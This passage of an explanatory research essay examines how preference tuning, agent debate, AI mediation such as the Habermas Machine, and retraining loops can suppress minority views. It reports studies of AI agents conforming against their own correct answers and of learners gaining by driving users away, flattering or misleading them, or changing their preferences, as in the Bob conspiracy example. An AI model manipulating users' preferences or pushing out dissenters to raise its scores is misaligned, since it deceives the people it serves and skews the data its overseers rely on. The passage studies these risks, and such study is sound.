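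They found lopsided starting points in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they generated two responses to a prompt, the starting model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, which tends to make longer replies less likely. But a long reply and a short one can express the same opinion, so a huge ratio between two texts doesn't show that the model favors one view that strongly.

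Their correction replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for variety. The model maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), and the optimum is

π(y) = e^r(y) / (sum of e^r over all responses).

With this bonus, a 60–40 split in preferences produces a 60–40 split in outputs, whatever the starting model did. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other bonus based only on π(y) does this, except those that differ by terms that don't affect the optimum.

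Applied directly, the method made the models produce nonsense, because the bonus rewarded them for spreading probability over the vast number of possible word strings, most of which are meaningless. One reply repeated the word "thank" over and over. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is generally lower for more natural text, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the correction to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model and kept a drift penalty for the rest.

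They tested this version on a public dataset of human preferences with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They measured the gap between the tuned model's relative preference for two responses and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. The correction reduced the gap from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the reward model is only a stand-in for people, and if it learned from majority-vote labels, matching it closely won't recover the minority's preferences.

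It's also unclear whether the corrected models wrote more varied text. Their entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are, was lower than that of models with standard tuning (0.79 against 1.05 for the Llama model in the main comparison). But their replies were more than twice as long, which makes the figures hard to compare.

Slocum and colleagues object that Xiao and colleagues' work includes no experiments in a generative setting. That seems a little harsh, because Xiao and colleagues did train language models and measure their output, although their main result concerns the relative probabilities of pairs. Slocum and colleagues prefer to keep the pull towards the starting model and adjust the bonus for variety separately. In theory, one setting of that bonus gives proportional output, apart from the starting model's influence, but they got the best results between that setting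 and standard tuning because quality fell as variety rose.

### When concentration is wanted

Noise in the ratings may explain part of that fall in quality. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in the dataset they used, and much of it is probably random error. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and the rest make a mistake, an assistant that reproduces this split gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. A tilt of 10 reduces that to 2%. A tilt is useful for the same reason when the assistant should refuse a dangerous request.

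Concentration can still do harm when a problem has a right answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A model that uses coordinates 40% of the time will almost certainly try them at least once in ten attempts. If tuning at a tilt of 10 cuts that 40% to 1.7%, the chance of trying them at least once falls to about 16%.

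The standard objective tilts the policy toward high-reward answers by the same amount for every prompt. A setting that corrects for careless ratings of arithmetic also reduces a moral view held by 40% of raters to 2% of the policy's answers, because the reward gap is the same size in both cases.

### Less varied output

Measurements on trained models can fail to distinguish between less varied output, output closer to one group's views, and less influence for a minority during training. An assistant that always uses the same one of two synonyms has lost variety without harming any dissenter. An assistant whose opinions are spread exactly like those of university graduates has varied opinions, but they are skewed toward that group. A group whose votes had no effect in training might still find its views in the output if the starting model already expressed them.

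Loss of variety has the most evidence. Slocum and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), among others, as finding that preference training makes output less diverse. In their own experiment, they trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for 5,000 steps on the same comparisons with different objectives, then had the models write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After standard tuning, the stories often repeated the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. The version with the separate bonus for variety produced less repetition. Because the data were the same, this is good evidence that the objective made a difference, though the experiment measured variety in story details rather than in values.

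In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that different companies' models also resemble one another. They asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and added eleven other topics. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of its 750 metaphors about time, and in 90.2% of a set of responses shared by the original team. The concentration is therefore real, but weaving made up only 3.3% of the shared set, and the remaining responses were spread across rarer images rather than forming a second cluster. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics.

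Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how convergence was measured. Jiang and colleagues treated two responses as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, and compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which score very low. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the low threshold doesn't account for all of the convergence. Neither study measured how often people given the same prompt would write about rivers. Both sets of figures come from finished models, so they don't show how much of the repetition comes from preference training.

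*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Augenstein, 2025) extracted 70 million factual claims from 27 models' answers on 155 topics connected with 12 countries, and found that the diversity of claims had grown substantially over three years. Every model was still less diverse than a web-search baseline, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. The growth is evidence against a steady narrowing of what models say, although a model could cover more facts and still give the same opinion every time.

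Uniform output can also limit what later training learns. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, illustrates with experiments that existing ways of collecting preferences can't learn certain preferences at all. This could happen, for example, when every candidate reply takes the majority's side. A rater who disagrees then has no reply that expresses their view, so the comparison records only which version of the majority's answer they dislike less.

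### Output closer to one group's views

Comparisons made in 2023 using US opinion surveys found that training on human feedback moved models' default answers further from those of the general public and changed which demographic groups the answers most resembled. Because these were released models, the comparisons couldn't separate the effect of tuning's tilt toward the majority from the effects of who rated the replies or what else the developers had changed. For example, if a company hires raters who mostly share one outlook, the model will misrepresent the country even if it represents those raters perfectly.

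Many later studies ask a model to answer as a member of a group. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models this way against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to politics. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others.

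Other studies also disagree about the direction of the error. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models understate or even reverse differences in attitudes between groups, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, by Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), found that artificial respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Their overview of the same research, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports especially frequent errors for Republicans and Black adults.

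A tilt towards each group's most common answer could produce both errors. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. If the model sharpened each group's split as much as a tilt of 10 does, it would report 88% and 12%, widening the gap from 10 points to 76. But if the true figures were 60% and 80%, it would report 98% and nearly 100%, and most of the gap would disappear. This is only a possible explanation. None of these studies compared the same models before and after preference training, so they can't show that tuning caused the errors.

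A model may also contain information about groups that its answers don't show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated the views of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity. These estimates matched people's real answers 52% to 66% better than the models' output did.

### Less influence in training

In the 60–40 example, the formula counts the 40 people in full, but they are outvoted, and at a tilt of 10 they get only 2% of the output.

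A strong tilt also changes how much one vote affects the output. At a tilt of 1, if one person in 100 switches sides, the output shifts by one percentage point. At a tilt of 10, the same switch shifts it by about 10 points when the sides are level, 0.6 points when they stand at 60–40, and almost nothing at 80–20. This applies equally to people on both sides. But at 80–20, the majority can lose a few votes with little effect, while the minority would have to win over dozens of people before the assistant's behaviour changed noticeably.

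A test of whether training works this way in practice would start from one model, change only the training, and track what happens to the losing view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, come closest to such a test. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, then tested the copies on questions left out of the training, including every question about work and family. They fine-tuned three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) directly on the chosen answers, and used preference-based methods on two of them.

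With direct fine-tuning, the models soon gave the favoured answer to nearly all the new questions, even when they had originally leaned the other way. They also became worse at arguing for the opposing view when explicitly told to, and this decline grew with more training and a stronger tilt. Users who disagree with the default answer are therefore also less able to get around it by asking for the other view.

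Much of this loss came with a failure to recognise which answer matched the opposing view. Outright refusal to give that answer was less common. After a little extra training on recognising both sides, the Llama model's ability to follow either view rose from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its new default. Some of the recovery may reflect the similar wording of the two tasks.

This design isolates training as the cause, but the main runs labelled one side as the unanimous favourite. The data therefore contained no minority that could lose influence, and a model that always gives the favoured side's answer matches its training data. In some runs, Dierking and colleagues reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of questions. This is closer to a divided population, but random reversals resemble careless rating more than a group that consistently holds another view.

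Many experiments that vary the tilt use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model, and aims for the same optimum. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that changing the penalty in DPO also changes the size of each training update. A stronger tilt comes with smaller updates, so after a fixed number of steps a model may have moved less than the formula predicts. If anything, this should have hidden the trend that Dierking and colleagues found in their DPO runs.

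Stronger tuning can also exaggerate dissent if the training data keep people's judgments separate. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) applied DPO to individual annotators' preferences about what counts as sexist. Disagreement was 72.5% at a tilt of 2, 79.2% at about 3 and 93.9% at 10, levels the study describes as overshooting. Adding comparisons that reflected the annotators' shared judgments reduced disagreement to 34.5%.

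## What happens to minority views when AI systems deliberate or mediate

Several models can discuss a question before an assistant answers it, and a model can also look for common ground between people who disagree. If tuning has cut a minority's view to 2% of an assistant's replies, the minority might do better in a discussion, because a participant can argue its case. It might also do worse, if participants go along with what most of the others already think.

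### Groups of models that follow the majority

Dolan (2026) reported in the PsyPost news article *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that conformity can lead AI agents to wrong answers and "unsafe values". The article covers a paper in *Science Advances* and two follow-up studies. The main paper first appeared as a preprint by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

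In the task, each agent starts with a random label, such as "Opinion A" or "Opinion B". One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's current opinions and picks one, until each agent has chosen about ten times. Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fitted nearly all of the models. If m is A's lead over B as a fraction of the group, the chance that an agent picks A is

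P(A) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With a 60–40 split, m is 0.2. If β is 1, the agent picks A about 60% of the time, which matches A's share. If β is 3, it picks A 77% of the time. So when β is well above 1, a minority gets less than its share of each new choice, and the loss compounds as more agents choose.

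For most models, β fell as the group grew, until the agents stopped reaching agreement. This happened above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The more capable models followed the majority more closely, though all of these models are now old.

In *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, De Marzo warns that groups can end up with decisions that none of their members would have made alone. The experiment can't show this, because the agents had no reason to prefer label A or B and so gave up nothing by switching.

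### When the model already leans one way

The follow-up on values used opinions with real content. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the same procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly in groups of 50. They added a second number to the formula, h, for the model's own leaning:

P(A) = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

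Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always moved to "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When 35 agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with each opinion. When 45 did, nearly every run ended with biological sex classification. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running the same model ended up favoring renewable energy no matter how few agents started with that view.

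De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split. By their formula, this could happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini. Calling this result "unsafe values" is misleading, because one of the pairs is cats and dogs, and a group that prefers dogs but settles on cats would count as misaligned.

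Under this formula, a minority's chances depend on whether the model already leans towards its view, as well as on the minority's size. Suppose β is 2, and an agent that sees an even split picks A 60% of the time. A large group then settles on A if A starts with more than about 40% support, so a 45% minority wins if it favours A but loses if it favours B. If the agent picks A 77% of the time at an even split, the group settles on A however little support A has at the start.

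Two other studies found that discussion can move a group away from what its members would choose separately. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, summarises experiments by Flint and colleagues in which randomly paired agents earn a reward for picking the same word. Some populations settled on a word that their members disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied over 10,000 communities of agents and found that discussing political statements often moved the communities to the right. If each agent had spoken for a person, people on the left would have lost influence for reasons unrelated to their numbers.

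These agents weren't representing anyone, though. In the opinion experiments, an agent has no access to what it said before, so it has no position to defend. An agent instructed to represent someone might keep its position much longer.

### How often a lone model gives in

The second follow-up adapted experiments from the 1950s in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, showed models an image with a question about lines, colours or dots, along with up to ten wrong answers from other participants. The models could do these tasks alone. Most models made steadily more errors as the number of wrong answers grew, and some were wrong almost every time. In such experiments with people, the error rate levels off at about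 30–40% after three or four wrong answers.

The tested model conformed much less when a fifth of the other participants gave the right answer, and hardly at all when half did. So one visible dissenter can make others less likely to conform, and filtering out dissenting answers before the models see them would remove this protection.

Other researchers find far less conformity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which gave models a similar test in text, reports rates indistinguishable from zero for every model when the prompt didn't name the experiment. Naming it changed nothing for two Llama models, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform, sometimes stating the correct answer and then overriding it to match the group. That looks more like acting out a famous experiment than giving in to pressure. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed 13.3% of the time when the prompt didn't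 identify the others, and 17.4% when the majority were AI systems rather than humans. The task and the wording of the prompt evidently matter a great deal, since rates range from zero to nearly 100%.

A model that changes its answer to match the majority may retain its earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models and found that agents that went along with a unanimous majority still represented their original premise. If earlier views do persist, a designer could recover some dissent by recording each agent's answer before the discussion starts.

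*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tests dissent over values more directly. The researchers gave 80% of the agents a private belief against a policy, led them to think that most others supported it, and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". In groups of 10 to 40, between 55% and 65% of the agents conformed to the apparent majority, even though most agents privately opposed the policy. Because the prompt asked the agents to fit in, the experiment is weak evidence of what they would do without that instruction, but a developer who tells agents to be agreeable might get a similar result.

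### Debates in which the minority is right

Developers use debates between models mainly to improve answers to factual and logical questions, so most studies test whether a correct minority can persuade the rest. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested this with logic puzzles. When most agents started right, they stayed right over 97% of the time. When most started wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 Mini agents in 30.0%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%.

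In the puzzles, agents in a minority kept a correct answer more readily than they gave up a wrong one. The larger problem seems to have been that they persuaded too few of the majority, who didn't listen, and so were outvoted at the end. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when to overturn a majority vote, takes the 3.6% as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments, which isn't quite what the puzzles showed.

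Whether the discussion itself reduces dissent depends on how agents respond to one another. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent as keeping a tally of support for each answer and adding the answers it hears. Suppose an agent's tally is 6 for A and 4 for B, and the other agents answer A 60% of the time. After another round, its tally is still 60% for A on average. In this model, more rounds of debate therefore don't change the average belief in the correct answer. The final vote turns a small lead into a win, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

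An agent with a β of 3, by contrast, would move from 60% to 77% after seeing a 60–40 split, so the minority would shrink before anyone voted. On mathematics questions, Zou found a third pattern, in which agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. This helps a minority that has a proof, but not people who want an assistant to be more cautious, because no calculation can show the others that they are right.

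### The Habermas Machine

A mediator can look for a position that people on both sides will accept, without requiring either side to win the argument. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five people, as follows:

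1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, counting everyone equally. Near-copies of a statement don't affect which one wins, unlike under the Borda count.
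5. The people rank the leading statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system writes revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the group ranks those too.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the system's first statements with those of a human mediator, and people chose the system's statement 56% of the time. The mediator was an ordinary participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for writing a statement the group preferred. In later experiments without a human mediator, participants preferred the system's revised statement to its first one between 64% and 68% of the time.

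To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues turned each text into numbers and placed it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then found the mix of majority and minority opinions that best matched the group's statement. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinion is at +1 and the minority's is at −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28, so it still favors the majority, but less strongly.

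Critiques probably explain the extra weight. The first statement mostly suits the majority, so the minority has more to object to, and the revision responds to those objections. A dissenter gets this benefit only by writing a critique. The final choice is still a vote, so a statement that four people like can win despite the fifth's objections.

People's own views moved closer together too. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The majority's side grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority's in 20–26%, so views moved slightly towards the majority overall. When other groups read each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement didn't increase. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, which counts against the idea that people just gave in to repetition. We can't tell from this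 whether the minority heard good reasons or preferred to go along with the group.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and again found greater agreement. Some minority positions gained support, such as making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, which rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

Critics mostly accept these results but question the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas didn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus. The same paper finds that critics commonly say people must also be able to trace how the system used their contributions and to contest the result. Tessler and colleagues anticipate such criticism, arguing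 that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement.

AI mediation can also miss dissenters because they decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that certain groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation. If those groups also hold unusual views, even a system that treats every participant fairly will leave those views out.

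### Agents that speak for individuals

Mediated discussion takes time, because people have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviews a person about an AI policy question, then joins a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent drafts and revises the policy.

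In the first trials, the researchers used simulated people and let the agents write policies in ordinary language. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. This suggests that a loosely worded statement can win approval without settling much, although real people may be harder to satisfy.

Anthis and colleagues therefore gave the agents a budget to divide between four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted:

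similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points).

If someone wants a 70/10/10/10 split and the group chooses 40/20/20/20, the differences add up to 60, so the similarity is 70.

Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, their speaking order and the models they ran on. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if that person told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the figures they wanted. Exaggerating the figures also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large had less than the rest. Telling an agent to argue logically instead of through personal stories made no significant difference.

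The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so the conditions very likely caused the differences. But with thousands of discussions, even small effects can be statistically significant. A dissenter who tells their agent to be brief and accommodating will still be discounted, even though every agent gets the same number of turns. A dissenter with a stubborn, long-winded agent could get more than their share of influence, at least until other people instructed their agents the same way.

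### What participants thought of their agents

In the next experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, the baseline, a single model interviewed them, read four mock interviews and wrote the policy alone.

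| | Own participation | Agent representative | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction when comparing all three, out of 10 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Gain in satisfaction questionnaire over the single model, in standard deviations | 0.38 | 0.26 | – |
| Gain in fairness rating over the single model, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.25 | – |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from the questionnaire. The same calculation gives 58% when people compared the three processes directly and 40% for ratings given during the discussions. The difference in fairness between having an agent and taking part directly wasn't statistically significant.

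Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". People liked being represented more when their agents were less cooperative. That fits the earlier finding about influence and would give companies that sell such agents a reason to make them less cooperative. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

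The other people in this experiment were all simulated, so no participant faced a real opposing majority. Simulated people can make some opinions look nearly universal, as Smith and colleagues found with survey respondents, so a participant could seem more isolated or more typical than they would among real people.

### What the fairness measures miss

Unlike the conformity experiments, the Habermas Machine and the pluralistic agents protect dissenters by collecting people's views in private before the group forms a shared one, and by keeping the original input available during later rounds. Privacy seems to matter for models as well as people, since Bellina and colleagues found that most models conformed more when their answers were public. But under both systems, the group still has to end up with one statement or one budget.

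Average scores can hide what happens to a dissenter at that point. Suppose four people want a 70/10/10/10 budget and a fifth wants 10/10/10/70.

| Final budget | Similarity for each of the four | For the fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58/10/10/22, the average of all five | 88 | 52 | 80.8 |
| 70/10/10/10, ignoring the fifth | 100 | 40 | 88 |

The average score goes up when the group ignores the dissenter. The dissenter scores much lower than the others even when everyone's wishes count equally, so a low score doesn't prove that an agent had too little influence. A better test would be to change one person's wishes, rerun the discussion and measure how far the budget moves.

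The Habermas Machine's minority weight avoids this problem because it compares the minority's influence on the statement with the minority's size. But the measure reduces each text to a position on a single line. A statement could move towards the minority's position by changing "must" to "should" and still leave out the minority's main reason. When outside judges compared the system's first statements with those of human mediators, they found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

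Ratings of fairness and satisfaction depend on what participants notice. They can tell whether a process seemed respectful, but they can't easily see that their agent lost influence because it spoke first or ran on a weaker model. Rising agreement is also ambiguous, because dissenters may have been persuaded or may have given up.

Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, describes a system in which agents representing different groups debate a policy and may finish without agreeing. The system then reports who the policy would affect and the reasons behind each position, and leaves the decision to policymakers. The minority's case reaches them intact, though they can still ignore it.

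## Whether a system gains by changing or losing the people who disagree

Voting rules and discussions take the people consulted as given. A system that keeps learning from its users can also affect who those users are and what they want. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, of whom 80 rate it 9 out of 10 and 20 rate it 2. Its developer tries to maximise

average approval = (sum of ratings from users who still respond) / (number of users who still respond).

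| What happens | Average approval | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7.6 | 760 |
| A compromise: the 20 now give 5, the 80 give 8.5 | 7.8 | 780 |
| The 20 leave, or stop giving ratings | 9.0 | 720 |
| The assistant persuades the 20 to give 9 | 9.0 | 900 |

Losing the dissatisfied users raises this measure seven times as much as compromising with them does. If the developer maximised the sum instead, the score would fall if those users left but would still rise if the assistant persuaded them. Persuasion may be harmless if the 20 were mistaken about something, but the score rises just as much if the assistant persuades them by flattering or misleading them.

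Companies do use measures of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's measure of "engagement depth" divides total engagement by the number of users who engaged at all. If 80 people send 30 messages a week and 20 send 5, depth is 25 messages, and it rises to 30 if the 20 stop sending any. Meta also tracks "breadth", which averages over everyone in the test and would fall if people stopped engaging. Seven of the eight versions it released to the public improved on both measures in week-long tests, so the gains probably didn't come from driving people away.

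### When poorly served people leave

A group can disappear even if the system never learns that losing it would help. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as a loop:

1. The developer trains a model to minimise the average loss (a measure of error) over its current users.
2. Group k experiences an average loss of Rₖ, and a share ν(Rₖ) of its members stay. The higher the loss, the fewer stay.
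3. New members join, bₖ of them in each round. If the group had λₖ members, it now has λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.
4. The developer retrains the model on data from whoever is there.

In the simplest example, one group wants the answer −1 and an equally large group wants +1. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the model's answer and the one they want, and the share of people who stay is e^−loss. The answer with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the first group then grows by 1% by chance and the second shrinks by 1%, the best answer moves to −0.01. The losses become about 0.98 and 1.02, so a slightly larger share of the first group stays than of the second. After the next round, the first group's lead is about 1.1%. The lead keeps growing until the model gives that group almost exactly what it wants.

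For losses such as squared error, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a balance between K equally large and equally well-served groups is unstable if

S > K × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

S measures how much a shift in the mix of users can raise one group's loss, and ν′(R) is the slope of the retention curve. In the example, S is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4. New arrivals counteract the loop because they join both groups equally. If the share who stay were e^(−2 × loss), only about 14% would stay each round, the right-hand side would be about 6.4, and the balance would hold. But if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best answer jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as the groups differ in size, and no retention curve can keep the balance.

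Hashimoto and colleagues also tested how people react to being poorly served. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, varying the first dialect's share of the data between 10% and 90%. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. The study therefore didn't observe anyone actually leaving, and the workers were copying a dialect that wasn't necessarily their own.

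The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current one. It gives no weight to examples whose loss is below a threshold and extra weight to those far above it. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only roughly how small the smallest group might be. In the autocomplete test, it raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, but left the majority slightly worse off. Its weakness is that careless or malicious data also produce high losses, which makes them hard to distinguish from a minority's data.

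### Evidence from recommender systems

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, calculate how large a majority has to be before a recommender starts to lose everyone else. In their model, users visit more often when the system correctly guesses whether they like popular or niche items, and less often when it guesses wrong. If both groups start out visiting equally often, the system begins to lose niche users when the majority's share exceeds

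p* = n / (n + o),

where n measures how strong the niche users' typical profile is, and o measures how much it overlaps with the majority's. If o is half of n, the threshold is two thirds. In one simulation it was only 35%, so with the users split evenly, the system kept one half and lost the other. If the profiles point in opposite directions, so that o is negative, the system keeps both groups whatever their sizes. The loss therefore depends on how well the system can tell people apart as well as on their numbers.

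Shashidhar and colleagues compared this with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Nearly half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the platform for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. That fits the model, but niche listeners may have left for other reasons, and the researchers only simulated the feedback between departures and retraining. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) also relies on simulation. In its simulation, users who receive no recommendation leave, and a population that starts balanced shifts towards the group with more interest in the platform's content.

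People don't always leave because of their views. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) followed discussions on Reddit and found that 70.5% of users appeared in only one of the periods studied. Those who returned were more active and better connected, whichever side they took. A developer who trained on their posts would still get a sample very unlike the wider population, even though nobody had pushed one side out.

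People can also protect their opinions by using a system less. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that users who cut back on recommended content can limit how far it shifts their opinions. But they also supply less data, so a dissenter who cuts back keeps their view and loses influence over the system's next version.

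### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

In the departure loop, the learner does not consider its effect on the audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, examine when a learner would start to exploit that effect. Whenever some types of user are harder to predict than others, the learner has an incentive to drive them away, because losing them raises its accuracy. But this incentive stays hidden from the learner if the training method never connects its actions with later changes in the audience.

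In one test, a learner predicts two numbers that are both zero on average, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, which makes that prediction worse, the other number becomes easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with modified copies of the best fifth, often produced learners that did. Each learner still learned only from its present error, but selection favoured those whose earlier predictions had made their task easier.

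Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. Users become more interested in whatever topic it puts at the top, and they come back more or less often depending on how much they like what they see. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed the audience faster. The researchers had built the possibility of such shifts into the environment, so the experiment shows that the training method affects how strongly a learner uses them. It doesn't show how often they happen in real services. The researchers also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This prevented the problem in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

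### Changing what people want

Persuading the 20 dissatisfied users keeps them in the data and changes their ratings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies when a system gains by changing people's preferences in this way. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. He values the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later showing at +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's reactions over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

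A more general version of the theorem covers cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Any one-time loss of reward from persuading the person eventually becomes small compared with the gain.

Shorter planning doesn't remove every incentive to influence people, because some influence benefits the system immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

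Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which of a person's preferences count. Five of them show the difficulty:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by creating preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | The person's original objections count for nothing |
| Those the person starts with | The system may block a change of mind that the person would welcome |
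| Those the person would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help the person improve on them |
| All of them: the system acts only if each would prefer this to its doing nothing | Often the system can do nothing |

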